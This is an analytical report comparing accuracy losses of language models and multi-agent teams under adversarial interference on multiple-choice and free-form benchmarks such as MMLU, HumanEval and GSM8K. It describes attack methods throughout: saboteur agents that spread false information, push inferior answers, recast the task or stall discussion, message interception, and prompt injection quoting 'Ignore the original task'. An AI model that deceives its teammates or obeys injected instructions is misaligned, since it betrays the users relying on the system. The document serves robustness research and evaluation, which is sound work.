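# Accuracy loss under adversarial inputs in free-form and multiple-choice tasks

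## Task formats, scores and kinds of attack

A robustness test measures how much accuracy a language model loses when someone tampers with its input. The loss depends a good deal on the kind of task. Tampering often reduces accuracy more in programming than on multiple-choice tests, because one wrong line can break a whole program, while a multiple-choice question asks only for a letter, and flawed reasoning can still lead to the right one. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, planted a saboteur in teams of language models and found the largest losses in writing code and biographies, with smaller ones on multiple-choice tests. Some attacks reverse this pattern, though, and part of the gap comes from how answers are graded rather than from the attack's effect on the model.

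In a multiple-choice task, the model must pick one of the listed answers to a question. In a free-form task, it must write the answer itself, such as a program, a biography or a number. Interference means anything an adversary or test designer does to the model's input to lower its accuracy.

### Five benchmarks and their scoring rules

The best-known multiple-choice test is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One of the easier questions is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", with the options (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B, and A is the result of subtracting 25 from 100 and forgetting to add one. With four options, random guessing gets 25% right, which is called the chance level.

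*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) points out that MMLU has become too easy for the strongest models. Many researchers now use a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. To make it, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) removed 5,886 questions that most of a panel of eight small models could answer, added new ones from science and engineering, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number from four to ten. Human experts then deleted supposedly wrong options that were in fact correct, which left 83% of the roughly 12,000 questions with ten options and an average of 9.47 options per question.

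Researchers can determine which option a model picked in several ways. Hendrycks and colleagues ended the prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token (a token is a word or piece of a word), so the model did not have to write an answer. Researchers can also compare the probabilities of the options' texts instead of their letters. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option, divides by the number of tokens so that long options are not penalized, and takes the option with the highest result as the model's choice. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, so the paper uses written answers for closed commercial models.

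MMLU-Pro also uses written answers. The model reasons in text, and a program then searches that text for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If the search fails, the program tries a second pattern, and if that fails too, it picks an option at random. The random pick matters little on an ordinary test but more under interference, where a model that rambles and never names an option still gets about one question in ten right.

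GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, graded only the final number. Later evaluations do much the same. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports exact matches with the reference answer, and other researchers tell the model to put its number in a box and extract it from there. A solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning therefore gets full marks. GSM8K is a free-form task with a very short answer to check, which puts it between a multiple-choice test and a programming task.

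The usual test for code is HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Each problem gives a function's name and a short description, and the model writes the rest. One of the simplest, `incr_list`, asks for a function that adds one to every element of a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The single line `return [i + 1 for i in l]` solves it, but changing only the plus sign to a minus makes the program useless.

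The grader runs each program against unit tests, which compare the function's output with known correct outputs. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the program must pass all of them, so one error anywhere makes the whole answer wrong. Results are usually reported as pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with one attempt. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the n all fail. For k = 1, the estimate is c/n.

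APPS, an earlier coding benchmark, reported both the share of problems solved outright and the share of unit tests passed. Chen and colleagues chose not to use the second, more lenient figure. The stricter score still depends on how thorough the tests are. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to the HumanEval problems, and pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% without any adversarial interference.

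The Biographies task in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) requires models to write bullet-point biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists. The researchers collected reference facts about each person from Wikipedia. A judge model, meaning a language model that grades free-form answers, then checked whether the biography was consistent with each fact in turn, answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The researchers ignored the "uncertain" verdicts and reported a percentage over the rest. Read literally, their description of that percentage counts the "no" verdicts as well, but it is an accuracy only if it means the share of "yes" verdicts.

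Biographies gives partial credit by counting each correct part separately, so a wrong date loses credit for one fact rather than the whole biography. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a model can invent a prize or a university post without penalty if no reference fact touches on it. Omissions may also carry little penalty, since a judge that finds no mention of a fact can reasonably reply "uncertain".

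Xie and colleagues reused Biographies and probably kept its partial credit, although they defined accuracy only as the proportion of tasks completed. If they had marked 100 biographies right or wrong, and 70% were right, the standard error would be about 4.6 points, but they report 1.91. On MMLU, where every answer is right or wrong, their margin of 3.66 is close to what the same formula gives. If they did keep partial credit, all-or-nothing scoring cannot be why accuracy on biographies fell so much in their experiment.

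### What the interference changes

Interference differs in what it alters, and the mildest kind alters only the surface of the text. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adds typos, stray spaces and split or merged words to the questions of MMLU, five other multiple-choice tests, GSM8K and HumanEval. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) mistypes, doubles or drops letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of a question's words, so that one MMLU question begins "Which ov thr following fallacies happens". These edits should leave the correct answer unchanged. Romanou and colleagues checked this for the four riskiest edits on their multiple-choice tests, and a judge model found crucial information missing in only five of 2,400 cases.

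Other interference alters the content by adding false statements. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a malicious agent recommends a nonexistent software library as if everyone used it. The rest of the team builds on it, and the program fails to run. The user's question stays intact, but the models are working from a false premise.

An attacker can also change the task itself, so that the model answers a different question from the one the user asked. Xie and colleagues describe a user who requests a solution to one coding problem while an agent keeps steering the discussion toward a related subtask, until the team delivers coherent code for the subtask instead. Prompt injection changes the task more directly, through planted text containing new instructions. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tried lines such as "Ignore the original task", followed by the answer the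 attacker wanted.

Attacks on multiple-choice tasks can also change the answer options. Kodavali and Singh reordered the options or replaced a wrong one with "None of these". In a harder variant, they replaced the right option with that phrase, which then became the correct answer. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* added plausible wrong options to MMLU-Pro. Free-form tasks have no options to change, so these results cannot be used to compare the two formats directly.

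Finally, the interference can come from a fellow agent in a multi-agent system, a group of language models that exchange messages to solve one task. This overlaps with the earlier kinds of attack, since the invented library and the shifted coding problem both arrived through another agent's messages. But a fellow agent can also persist in ways that a single planted sentence hardly can. It can argue for the same inferior answer turn after turn, answering each objection with an appeal to caution or simplicity. It can also prolong the discussion with needless checks, an attack that Xie and colleagues designed more to waste time and tokens than to cause mistakes.

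### Adversarial edits and random noise

Interference is adversarial in the strict sense if someone chose it to cause errors. Lan and colleagues went furthest in this respect. They used the probabilities and scores of Jev, a model that selects among supplied choices instead of writing text, to search for edits that would make it fail, then tried the same edits on other models. The malicious agents of Xie and colleagues and injected instructions written from a fixed template are also adversarial, though nobody tuned their wording against a particular target model.

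The typos in *Brittlebench* and *LANTERN* are generated by a program that picks words and letters at random, without using the model's answers. Researchers often use this kind of noise as a stand-in for an attack because it is easy to generate, repeatable and similar to what real users type. But it measures the damage from typical typos, while an attacker looks for the most damaging ones. A model that stays accurate under random typos may still fail on a few that were chosen to cause errors.

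The distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial tests can be unclear. Romanou and colleagues group their edits by type and report accuracy under the edit in each group that lowered it most, which introduces some selection after the fact. Reordering answer options is also not adversarial in itself, but it becomes so if the tester searches for the order in which each model does worst.

A search for edits that make a model answer wrongly will also find edits that ruin the question. Lan and colleagues therefore had two other language models answer each edited item, and accepted an edit only if both still found the correct answer. Of the items Jev originally got right, 69.7% had at least one edit that led it to a wrong answer before this check, and 36.6% did after it. Some of the rejected edits may have been valid attacks that also fooled the checkers, but a test without such a check would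 probably have greatly overstated the model's weakness.

### What a drop measures

Clean accuracy is accuracy without interference. The drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under interference, in percentage points. In one of the setups of Xie and colleagues, a team of models solved 84% of HumanEval problems when left alone and 55% when one member spread false information, a drop of 29 points. As a share of the original 84% the loss is about 35%, and the two figures are easy to confuse. (A normalised drop divides instead by the distance between clean accuracy and the chance level.)

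Similar-looking numbers can measure different things. The "drop" that Romanou and colleagues report is the largest in each group of edits. Lan and colleagues use an attack success rate, which covers only the questions a model answered correctly before the attack. In its most common form, this rate counts a success if any of several edits works. Attacks also turn a few wrong answers into right ones by luck. Those gains reduce the drop but don't affect the success rate, so the success rate will usually be larger.

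Even when everyone computes the accuracy drop the same way, it reflects both changes in the model's behaviour and properties of the score. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) expresses the measured change as the true change plus the change in the instrument's error. A scoring rule that is equally error-prone before and after can make an effect look smaller, but only a rule whose errors shift along with the model can create an apparent effect or reverse the direction of a real one.

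Their own case concerns quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They compressed one small model to 4 bits and tested it on 2,000 questions that ask the model to choose a true answer over a made-up one. When they compared the likelihoods of the answer texts, adjusted for length, accuracy rose by 9.8 points. Without the length adjustment, it rose by 0.8 points, which was not significant. When they compared answer letters instead, accuracy fell by 13.6 points. Averaging over both orders of the options reduced this loss to 7.3 points, so a good part of it depended on which answer came first.

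Quantization is not an attack, and models this small often handle lettered options badly, so swings of that size should not be expected from a large model under interference. The equation still holds. Suppose some planted text leaves a model's reasoning intact but makes it drop the required answer format. A grader that looks for a boxed number marks every such answer wrong. On MMLU-Pro, about a tenth of them count as right because of the random pick. If the grader compares the probabilities of the letters, the score may not change at all.

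## The experiment with a malicious agent on six benchmarks

Xie and colleagues make the clearest claim that accuracy falls more on free-form tasks than on multiple-choice tests. Their agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and each attacked team had one malicious member. The teams worked on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and four free-form ones, GSM8K, HumanEval, Biographies and Arithmetic. Arithmetic is a set of calculation problems that Du and colleagues had introduced alongside Biographies.

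Xie and colleagues organised the agents in three ways. In a centralised team, a coordinator splits the task among solvers, and a validator then checks the result. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the problem as equals and vote. In a layered team, an analyst at the top breaks the task down, specialists solve the parts, and a validator at the bottom checks and combines their work.

The experiment tested every team without interference and under each of four attacks. The malicious agent spread false information, argued for an inferior answer, presented the task as a different one, or dragged out the discussion. Its position in the team was random, so in a centralised team it could be the coordinator or a solver. The experiment used 100 randomly sampled questions for each team and benchmark, and produced 90 accuracy figures.

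The headline figures come from the decentralised team, whose accuracy under false information fell from 84% to 55% on HumanEval and from 70% to 45% on Biographies, but only from 85% to 76% on MMLU. Xie and colleagues suggest that a falsehood presented as common knowledge does more damage in code and biographies because these tasks depend on facts that the agents share.

### The full results

The rest of the figures support the claim only in part. These are the accuracies, in percent:

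| Team | Interference | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Arithmetic | HumanEval | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | None | 85 | 58 | 96 | 62 | 84 | 70 |
| | False information | 76 | 51 | 67 | 48 | 55 | 45 |
| | Inferior answer | 73 | 46 | 85 | 57 | 74 | 68 |
| | Recast task | 79 | 50 | 89 | 55 | 51 | 61 |
| | Delay | 83 | 57 | 95 | 62 | 77 | 73 |
| Centralised | None | 76 | 57 | 93 | 63 | 72 | 63 |
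| | False information | 70 | 51 | 84 | 50 | 61 | 52 |
| | Inferior answer | 62 | 43 | 82 | 56 | 67 | 60 |
| | Recast task | 68 | 52 | 87 | 58 | 56 | 60 |
| | Delay | 74 | 56 | 94 | 67 | 70 | 65 |
| Layered | None | 84 | 66 | 94 | 71 | 76 | 64 |
| | False information | 76 | 57 | 73 | 57 | 66 | 53 |
| | Inferior answer | 72 | 50 | 87 | 63 | 72 | 59 |
| | Recast task | 79 | 52 | 69 | 65 | 62 | 60 |
| | Delay | 87 | 61 | 95 | 69 | 73 | 63 |

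Xie and colleagues did not publish averages over the three teams. Calculated from the table above, the average drops in percentage points are as follows (a minus sign means that accuracy rose):

| Interference | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Arithmetic | HumanEval | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 7.7 | 7.3 | 19.7 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| Inferior answer | 12.7 | 14.0 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
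| Recast task | 6.3 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 5.3 |
| Delay | 0.3 | 2.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 4.0 | −1.3 |
| All four attacks | 6.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 12.0 | 5.8 |

Under false information, the claim holds more widely than Xie and colleagues stated. All four free-form tasks lost more accuracy than either multiple-choice test, and GSM8K had the largest average loss. The length of the graded answer therefore can't fully explain the losses, since a GSM8K answer is a single number and a biography is a list of facts.

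When the malicious agent argued for an inferior answer, the order reversed, and accuracy fell more on both multiple-choice tests than on any of the free-form tasks. On Biographies, it fell by only 3.3 points, compared with 15.7 under false information. Xie and colleagues noticed that this attack reduced accuracy particularly sharply on multiple-choice tests, but they left this out of their general conclusion about open-ended tasks.

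Recasting the task did not divide the benchmarks by format. HumanEval lost 21.0 points, far more than anything else, while Arithmetic and Biographies lost slightly less than MMLU. Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to programming and mathematics to how much those tasks depend on reading the problem exactly as stated. The GSM8K average of 12.7 rests mostly on the layered team, which fell from 94% to 69%. The other two teams lost 7 and 6 points. (The paper's text describes the layered team's GSM8K accuracy as high under every attack, which doesn't fit that 69%, or the 73% under false information.)

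Dragging out the discussion hardly affected accuracy, as Xie and colleagues intended. It mainly increased token use, by 68% for the decentralised team on MMLU. The accuracy figures for this attack still indicate how much the results vary by chance. In six of the 18 comparisons, the attacked team did better than the clean one, by up to four points, so a difference of three or four points between two cells of the table is weak evidence of a real effect.

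Over all four attacks, HumanEval lost the most accuracy and Biographies the least; Xie and colleagues had singled out both tasks. The two multiple-choice tests lost 7.5 points on average and the four free-form tasks 8.6. Leaving out the delay attack raises all the averages but doesn't change the order of the benchmarks. These overall figures depend on which attacks the researchers chose. Another attack based on false information would have widened the gap between the formats, and another based on advocacy would have closed or reversed it.

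### How certain the headline contrast is

HumanEval's drop of 29 points and MMLU's drop of 9 differ by 20 points. Each of the four accuracies behind that difference comes from only 100 questions. If the samples are independent, its standard error is

√[(0.84 × 0.16 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 100] ≈ 0.083,

or 8.3 points. The margins that Xie and colleagues report give almost the same result. The difference is thus about 2.4 standard errors from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 36 points. Even taken at face value, this is good evidence that HumanEval lost more than MMLU in this team and poor evidence of how much more.

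Xie and colleagues probably gave a team the same 100 questions with and without the attack, so the samples may not be independent. In that case, the standard error is likely to be smaller. It could be as low as 5.4 points if the attack only turned correct answers wrong. Some wrong answers surely turned right as well, so the true figure should lie between 5.4 and 8.3 points.

A bigger problem is that this comparison stands out because it is one of the most extreme. Across the twelve combinations of team and attack, the difference between HumanEval's drop and MMLU's ranges from 27 points, for the decentralised team with a recast task, to −9, for the centralised team with an inferior answer. The headline figure of 20 is the second largest. The average difference is about 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 4. Without the two largest, the average falls to 1.6.

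The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to allow for this selection. It multiplies a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two tasks were equally vulnerable, by the number of comparisons. Assuming independent samples, the correction raises the headline comparison's p-value from about 0.016 to about 0.19. The 27-point difference for the recast task is still significant after the correction, at roughly 0.01. So HumanEval was more vulnerable than MMLU to at least one attack on at least one team, but the false-information result, which people are most likely to quote, is weaker than it looks.

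Averaging over the teams helps a little. Under false information, HumanEval lost 9.0 points more than MMLU, with a standard error of 4.8. Combining the benchmarks by format helps more:

| Interference | Average drop, two multiple-choice tests | Average drop, four free-form tasks | Free-form minus multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 7.5 | 16.4 | 8.9 |
| Inferior answer | 13.3 | 6.5 | −6.8 |

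The standard error of each difference in the last column is about 3 points. These estimates use the published margins except on GSM8K, where the margins look too small. Xie and colleagues report a margin of 3.0 points at 67% accuracy, but the margin for 100 right-or-wrong answers would be 4.7 points.

Switching from false information to advocacy changed which format lost more accuracy. The difference between the formats' losses went from 8.9 to −6.8 points, a change of nearly 16 points, or about five times the standard error of the change. Chance in the sampling of questions is very unlikely to explain it. This is the firmest result in the experiment, and the evidence that either format is more fragile in general is much weaker.

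The standard errors reflect only the random variation in which questions were sampled. They don't measure how much the results would differ on other multiple-choice or free-form benchmarks. Only two of the six benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice, and many of MMLU-Pro's questions come from MMLU.

### Other differences between the benchmarks

Even a certain difference between HumanEval and MMLU would not show that the answer format caused it, since the benchmarks also differ in subject matter and scoring. Difficulty varies too: the clean teams solved 93% to 96% of GSM8K but only 57% to 66% of MMLU-Pro, so an attack on MMLU-Pro had fewer correct answers to spoil. A fair test of format would put the same questions to the same teams with and without answer options, which Xie and colleagues did not do. (A later section adjusts the drops for the chance level.)

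The attacks may not have been equally strong on every task. An inferior multiple-choice option is wrong, but an inferior program may still work. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the malicious agent persuades the team to add so much error handling that the code becomes hard to maintain, but it still runs. Such a program would pass unit tests of the kind HumanEval uses, so some of HumanEval's apparent resistance to this attack may be damage that its score doesn't measure.

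The researchers' test of defences fits this reading. Against the advocacy attack, they tried removing the malicious agent from the team. Accuracy on knowledge and arithmetic tasks recovered by around 10 points in several set-ups, but accuracy on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell for all three kinds of team. Xie and colleagues suggest that HumanEval benefits from having more agents, which would mean that even an agent pushing clumsy solutions contributed something.

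The experiment also used only one model, and a weak one by current standards. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) cites a score of 87.08% on HumanEval for a single GPT-4o-mini agent that reasons step by step. The clean teams of Xie and colleagues scored between 72% and 84%. The prompts and question samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that teamwork was not helping much on programming even without an attack. Lee and colleagues call HumanEval trivial for modern models and built harder programming tasks for their experiments. It is unknown how the six benchmarks would rank with a team of stronger models.

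### Whether other experiments find the same order

A good replication would attack the same team on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval and report each result separately. Researchers often measure accuracy without an attack on all three, then run the attack on only one. *AnyMAC* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of GPT-4 agents on six benchmarks, including these three, but added a malicious agent only on MMLU, where existing methods lost up to 11.0 points and its own method lost 1.3. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also covered all three without an attack, but reported attack results only for GSM8K. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) tested teams with up to 80% adversarial agents, but averaged accuracy over all its benchmarks, which hides any difference between tasks.

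*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) appeared about a year before the work of Xie and colleagues. It found that faulty agents reduced performance on code generation by 22.6%, more than on mathematics, translation or text evaluation. This supports the idea that code is fragile, but it doesn't settle how code compares with multiple-choice tests, because the four tasks did not include MMLU or a similar test.

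*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025), also an earlier paper, comes closest to a direct comparison. Its attacker intercepts messages between honest agents instead of joining the team. The researchers tested this attack on HumanEval and on the biology and physics questions of MMLU, in eight set-ups that combined two software frameworks with different communication structures. When the attacker sought a particular outcome, the attack succeeded more often on HumanEval than on either MMLU subject in all eight set-ups. The success rates averaged 91% for HumanEval and about 60% for each MMLU subject.

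A second version of the attack aimed only to make the team refuse its task. It succeeded more often on the biology questions than on HumanEval in every set-up, averaging 95% and 85% respectively. It averaged 86% on physics. As in the experiment of Xie and colleagues, which task was more vulnerable depended on the attacker's goal. However, these figures are attack success rates, not drops in accuracy. Getting a team to produce a chosen output in a program may also not be comparable to getting it to give a chosen multiple-choice answer.

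Two papers from 2026, taken together, point against the headline result, with larger losses on a multiple-choice benchmark than on a free-form one. Both corrupted one agent and used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI. *Agent Q-Mix* tested teams of three on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy fell by 2.86 to 10.00 points depending on how the team was organised. *TopoDIM* used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and reported drops of only 0.3 to 1.2 points. LLM-Debate, a method in which agents discuss one another's answers, was tested in both papers and lost 8.57 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench.

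This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two papers used different attack instructions and may have used teams of different sizes. The percentages in *Agent Q-Mix* are also consistent with a sample of only 70 questions, in which case its smallest drop amounts to two questions. But the results show that a malicious agent need not reduce accuracy on coding tasks much when the model is stronger.

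The multiple-choice format doesn't guarantee a mild loss either. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) tested teams of five agents on MMLU. When three of the five gave misleading reasoning, accuracy fell as low as 19.6%, below the chance level of 25%. Xie and colleagues' experiment is a fairly gentle test because it uses only one malicious agent among several honest ones.

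Lee and colleagues compared several kinds of agent teams on programming tasks and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini. The programming tasks were much longer than HumanEval's and asked for complete web applications or programs with a graphical interface. Most of the experiments used random faults instead of an attacker. These faults scrambled, deleted or replaced words in some agents' instructions or in the messages they passed on.

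Two of the existing methods ran on all of these tasks. One is AgentVerse, which recruits a team to suit each problem. The other, known as C+I, adds agents that challenge and inspect the others' work. These are their drops under random faults, in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies:

| Method | Fault | Graphical programs | Web applications | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
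| C+I | Corrupted instructions | 48.8 | 32.8 | 12.8 |
| C+I | Corrupted messages | 20.7 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| AgentVerse | Corrupted instructions | 21.9 | 30.5 | 31.3 |
| AgentVerse | Corrupted messages | 28.6 | 39.5 | 34.5 |

With C+I, programming lost more than GPQA-Diamond under both kinds of fault. With AgentVerse, GPQA-Diamond lost more than graphical programs under both, and almost as much as web applications. Changing only how the team was organised therefore changed how the tasks ranked by loss.

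Lee and colleagues also ran attacks modelled on those of Xie and colleagues. When the attacker tampered with the agents' outputs, C+I's accuracy on graphical programs fell from 68% to 4%. They reported results for these attacks only on the two programming benchmarks, so there is no multiple-choice figure from GPQA-Diamond for comparison.

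## How guessing and answer options support a multiple-choice score

Even a model that has lost all its knowledge can guess the right answer one time in k, on average, when a question has k options. Interference that merely confuses a model should therefore not push its MMLU accuracy much below the chance level of 25%, so even a perfect score could fall by only about 75 points. HumanEval has almost no floor, because a random program very rarely passes the tests.

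*Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers asked models about the outfits a character wears in a long video, first with answer options and then without. One small model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, scored 23.3% with options and 2.9% without them (equivalent to three half-credits on 52 questions). Interference could have removed everything this model knew about the outfits while hardly changing its multiple-choice score.

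### The normalised drop

If a model knows the answers to a share q of the questions and guesses the rest with chance accuracy c, its overall accuracy is q + (1 − q)c. The decentralised team of Xie and colleagues scored 85% on MMLU without interference, which is consistent with knowing 80 answers in 100 and guessing 5 of the other 20 correctly. Under false information it scored 76%, or 68 known answers and 8 correct guesses. On this reading, the team lost 12 known answers to the attack but gained three correct guesses, so its score fell by only nine points.

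The normalised drop corrects for this:

normalised drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy under interference) / (clean accuracy − chance level)

The MMLU team's chance-corrected loss is 9/60, or 15%. This equals 12/80, the share of known answers that the model lost under attack. The two are always equal if the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. But real models also have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time, and the formula counts some of those correct guesses as knowledge.

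The correction becomes unstable when clean accuracy is close to chance, because the denominator is then small and uncertain. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, on 415 four-option questions from the science test GPQA. It scored 31.1%, about six points above chance, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. If interference lowered this score by three points, the normalised drop would be 49%. The drop would be 79% if clean accuracy were one standard error lower, and 36% if it were one standard error higher. For a model that scores 85% on MMLU, the same three-point loss would be a normalised drop of just 5%.

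The chance level can be hard to determine. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used 10% for MMLU-Pro on its Open LLM Leaderboard. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that this ignores the questions with fewer than ten options. These questions have three to nine options, according to *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026). Given that range and the average of 9.47 options per question, the true chance level is between about 10.8% and 11.5%.

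Correcting each question separately for guessing avoids the problem. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of options, so random guessing averages zero for any k. A wrong answer loses a third of a point with four options and a ninth with ten.

### The malicious-agent results after correction

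The next table shows the corrected results of Xie and colleagues' experiment, averaged over the three kinds of team and all four attacks. The correction uses a chance level of 10% for MMLU-Pro and zero for the free-form tasks.

| Benchmark | Clean accuracy (%) | Chance level (%) | Drop (points) | Normalised drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 60.3 | 10 | 8.2 | 16.2 |
| HumanEval | 77.3 | 0 | 12.0 | 15.5 |
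| MMLU | 81.7 | 25 | 6.8 | 11.9 |
| GSM8K | 94.3 | 0 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic | 65.3 | 0 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| Biographies | 65.7 | 0 | 5.8 | 8.8 |

After normalisation, HumanEval no longer stands out, because it lost about the same share of its usable accuracy as MMLU-Pro. MMLU also moved ahead of GSM8K. A chance level of 11.5% for MMLU-Pro would raise its normalised drop only to 16.7%. The chance level of zero for Biographies is more doubtful, since a vague biography that mentions a professorship and a few awards may agree with some of the reference facts. A higher chance level would raise the normalised drop for Biographies above 8.8%.

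After subtracting the chance level, the average relative loss is 14.1% on the two multiple-choice tests and 11.3% on the four free-form tasks, whereas the raw drops were 7.5 and 8.6 points. Subtracting the chance level accounts for only part of this change. Dividing each drop by clean accuracy, with no allowance for guessing, already brings the two formats almost level, at 10.9% and 11.3%, because the teams started from a low score on MMLU-Pro. The gap of about three percentage points between the chance-adjusted averages has a standard error of about four, so they don't show that either format is more fragile.

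The picture differs by attack:

| Interference | Multiple-choice, normalised drop (%) | Free-form, normalised drop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 14.0 | 21.8 |
| Inferior answer | 25.1 | 8.4 |
| Recast task | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Delay | 2.6 | 0.4 |

After the correction, false information still hurt the free-form tasks more, and each of the four lost a larger share than either multiple-choice test. But the evidence is weaker. The raw difference between the formats was about three times its standard error, while the corrected difference of 7.7 percentage points is only about one and a half times its standard error, because dividing by a smaller range also magnifies the noise in the multiple-choice results. The recast task had seemed to hurt free-form tasks more on average, but the corrected results show no difference between the formats.

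In the decentralised team, which produced the headline figures, false information reduced usable accuracy by 35% on HumanEval, 36% on Biographies and 15% on MMLU. If HumanEval had also lost 15%, its score would have fallen by 12.6 points instead of 29. Correcting for guessing therefore explains only about 4 of the 20 points between HumanEval's drop and MMLU's. The rest needs another explanation, or was partly luck, given how extreme this comparison was.

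### What the options give away

Chance accuracy is the right baseline only if a model that doesn't know the answer finds every option equally plausible. The options often contain clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on held-out questions from MMLU and 41% on those from MMLU-Pro.

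The second result is more surprising, since MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU to make guessing harder. Its chance level is about 15 points lower, yet the model scored slightly higher on it when shown only the options. Chandak and colleagues suspect the cause is the extra wrong options, which GPT-4-Turbo wrote. Wrong answers from a language model may share a style that distinguishes them from the right ones.

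A model can benefit from the answer options without special training. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when researchers showed it only the options and asked for an answer. Using 23% as the floor instead of 10% would raise MMLU-Pro's normalised drop in the malicious-agent experiment from 16% to 22%. A floor of 41% would raise it to 42%, but that is an extreme assumption because the agents had no special training and a model that can read the question may ignore the clues in the options.

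In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options from three tests without the questions, and every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science. For one question, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. That was the correct answer, although the question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the correct answer.

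Models usually succeeded without such shortcuts. The researchers classified 180 written chains of reasoning on ARC and found that models also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model attempted a reconstruction and answered correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues therefore object to treating all success without the question as a flaw in the test, since much of it takes skill.

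The objection is probably right, but it matters less for a robustness test than for a test of ability. If an attacker scrambles the question but not the options, a model that can infer the question from the options will keep some of its accuracy whether or not the objection is right. A free-form task has no options, so a model can't recover the question this way.

Options can also help a model that has read the question and worked out a wrong answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on the same calculation problems in two forms, one with four answer options and one that required a program to compute the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 94.5% of the time, or 92.7% after correction for chance. Its programs were right 61.9% of the time, even when any value within 20% of the correct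 one counted. Guessing accounts for less than two points of this gap of almost 33. Some of the rest may come from the difficulty of writing a working program, but the responses also showed models computing a badly wrong value and then choosing the nearest option.

### Accuracy that survives without the evidence

The most direct way to find a test's real floor is to remove the material the questions are about and see what score remains. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) did this with six video benchmarks. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model that can process video, the questions and options but no video. On average, it kept 51% of the accuracy it had with the video.

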